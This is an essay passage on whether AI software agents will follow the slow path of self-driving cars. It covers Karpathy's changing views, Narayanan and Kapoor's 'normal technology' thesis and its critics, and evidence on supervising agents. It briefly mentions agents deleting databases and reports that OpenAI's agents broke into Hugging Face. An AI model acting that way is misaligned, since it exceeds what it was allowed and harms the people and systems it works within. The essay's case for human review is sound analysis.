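Karpathy also asked about the hidden workers who help robotaxis remotely. He said that companies hadn't removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". Waymo has only one remote assistant for about every 40 cars. For software agents, the hidden person could be a colleague who repairs the agent's code, or a customer who discovers that a refund went to the wrong account. A company that counts only the hours its programmers saved would miss both.

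### From a "decade of agents" to "basically work"

In the same interview, Karpathy rejected the slogan that 2025 was the year of agents and spoke instead of the "decade of agents". By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern whom a company might hire. He said current agents "just don't work" in that role because they couldn't remember what people told them and were poor at using a computer. His ten-year estimate was a feeling based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail.

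Karpathy himself wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left the rest to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a February 2026 post, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks". By March he hadn't written a line of code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026).

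The Decoder's headline exaggerates Karpathy's reversal by saying he had earlier called AI agents useless. In October he had called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily, denying only that they could replace an employee. Willison (2025) made the same distinction the day after Patel published the interview. He wrote that agents that could replace people and keep learning weren't coming in 2025, but that coding agents that were very good at using tools had already arrived.

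Karpathy still thinks agents need a lot of supervision. He says they make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, don't ask when something is unclear, and may write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He compared their errors to those of a slightly careless junior developer and advised anyone whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk", which is equivalent to Level 2 in driving. He also noticed that he was slowly losing his ability to write code by hand, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

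So the reversal contradicts part of his forecast but does little to weaken the comparison with driving. The history of cars gave no reason to rule out a supervised product that people found very useful. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, and owners of its cars still have to watch the road. Agents could likewise be useful all day for years while remaining too unreliable to work unsupervised.

The speed of the change is harder to fit into the comparison. Karpathy had expected to spend a decade working through the agents' weaknesses, but about two months later he was leaving most of his programming to them. As he is only one, unusually skilled programmer, his habits are weak evidence about how others work, but they are better evidence about forecasting. In 2014 he thought driverless cars were closer than they were, and by 2025, after years of hearing premature predictions, he seems to have overcorrected.

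The comparison would fail more seriously if companies could stop checking agents' work on important software without suffering more faults. He and colleagues found an early sign of this at the company they studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of changes and developers didn't have to reverse more of them. But a company can start by ending review of its least important changes, just as a robotaxi operator starts with easy streets.

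Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarises a later interview in which Karpathy gave a reason for coding's early start. AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check reliably, because the check gives a clear signal to train on. A model can write a program, run it and learn from the outcome millions of times without harming anyone, whereas a driving model can learn this way only in simulation.

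### Safety as a limit on learning

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already built a theory on this difference. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In their view, people can keep control of AI as they did of those technologies.

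They describe progress in driving as a loop in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess in hours through a similar loop by playing against itself. They argue that driving took more than two decades because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the last.

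Suppose a company drives 100,000 miles in its first year and decides it can safely triple its mileage each year, but no more. It will take more than eight years to reach a billion miles a year, a ten-thousandfold increase. A program that plays chess against itself can increase the number of games it plays by the same factor in an afternoon, because losing a game harms no one.

Some faults also appear only in real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, mentions Waymos that crowded into a car park at night and kept honking at one another. That was merely annoying, but Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals after doing well in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and a prediction that depends on treatment having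 started comes too late to help.

People who consider driving a good guide expected software agents to have the same gap as self-driving cars between what they can do and what they do reliably. Booking travel or answering customers is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still serious enough that a company can't let an agent learn by making them with real customers. Much of what employees know about how their organisation works also isn't written down, so an agent might have to learn it separately at each organisation.

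This theory explains the success of coding agents fairly well, because a program is one of the few products that a machine can test cheaply and safely. The essay's description of programming is more out of date. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest". A year later, programmers at the company that He and colleagues studied were merging twice as many changes as before, though AI may not account for all of the increase.

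*Lab vs. Life* anticipated two replies from people who expect faster progress. The first is that developers might be able to perfect some skills, such as coding, in the laboratory. The second is that an AI that became superhuman at coding might then do well in other fields without much practice there. The first has proved largely right, but the evidence so far is against the second. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading agents. They see a "growing chasm" between work that a computer can check and open-ended work. The reviewers judged only a few papers, from models that developers have since improved on, so the gap could narrow.

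### Critics of the "normal technology" view

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects mainly to the comparison with electricity. It argues that AI seems closer to social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. It also argues that AI can do the thinking itself, whereas earlier inventions helped people think or act. On this view, slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about what the technology can do.

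The driverless cars partly support that objection. Boston has no robotaxis because of Massachusetts law, which doesn't affect how well Waymo's cars drive. But Waymo's cars are off California's freeways because of how they drove. People who want to know how soon AI will change their work need to count both kinds of delay. The author partly concedes this, writing that Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

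A sharper criticism concerns the code around an AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that better models hadn't removed the need for people to write the rest of a product by hand, such as its user interface and business rules. Their critic considers this already disproved, since Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. That weakens the claim that people must type the code, but it doesn't show that a product can do without such code or that nobody has to decide what the product should do.

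The critic also compares sceptics of AI with sceptics of computer chess. David Levy, a chess master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won only 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. For some years afterwards a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone, but around 2013 the human stopped adding anything. If that happened in programming, the reviewer who closely watches the agent would eventually stop being useful.

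Chess is unusually favourable to machines, however, because it has exact rules and a program can play as many games as needed. Sceptics of driverless cars were also right for years, but they have been proved wrong one city at a time, and some are still right about freeways. Automation of work that depends on customers, colleagues and changing circumstances will probably progress more like driverless cars than like chess.

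Some of the dispute is about the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, had to explain that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that a technology on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". Narayanan's substantive prediction is that AI's effects will take "decades, not months or years".

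### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Their 2026 essays apply the argument to programmers and put more weight on responsibility than on reliability. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published that June in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. Agents have greatly shortened the building. They argue that better models won't greatly shorten the other two stages, because people will still have to choose what is worth making and answer for the result. They expect engineers to become something like crane operators, who direct a machine that does the heavy lifting.

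Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss evidence on what happens when nobody supervises agents. In SWE-chat, a collection of agent sessions that programmers volunteered to share, code accepted without review introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Volunteers may not be typical, as they point out, but a difference that large would give most companies a reason to keep reviewing agents' code.

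Their treatment of failures is less convincing. They call stories about agents that delete databases "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is unusual. But news coverage is a poor measure of how often failures happen, and they acknowledge that the lack of data on poorly supervised AI is one of the most critical gaps. A month after they wrote this, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

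*Lab vs. Life* sums up their position as a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that AI won't quickly become so general that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and the choice is to keep people in charge of it. A state agency makes that choice for self-driving cars in California, but for most software, each company decides how much its staff will check.

Narayanan qualified the prediction in a July 2026 speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). He said the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, such as AI systems that improve their own successors. This makes the view more defensible and harder to test, since a sudden acceleration would count as the exception. He also said that the slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around a technology, had barely begun even in software engineering. When factories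 electrified, owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric generator gained little. The large gains took about 40 years and came only after owners rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line.

The 2025 essay used driving to illustrate how safety slows a technology down. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were citing resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans" as an example of people defending the status quo at the expense of progress. The evidence that these cars are safer is strong for injuries involving Waymo's cars on city streets, but not yet for deaths or for other companies. The two uses of driving are compatible, because opposition can continue after a machine has become safe. In Boston, unions and councillors organised against Waymo when it was ready to start operating there, after years of driverless service elsewhere. Software agents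 may likewise meet their strongest opposition when they become reliable enough to work alone, since they could then replace the people who now check them.
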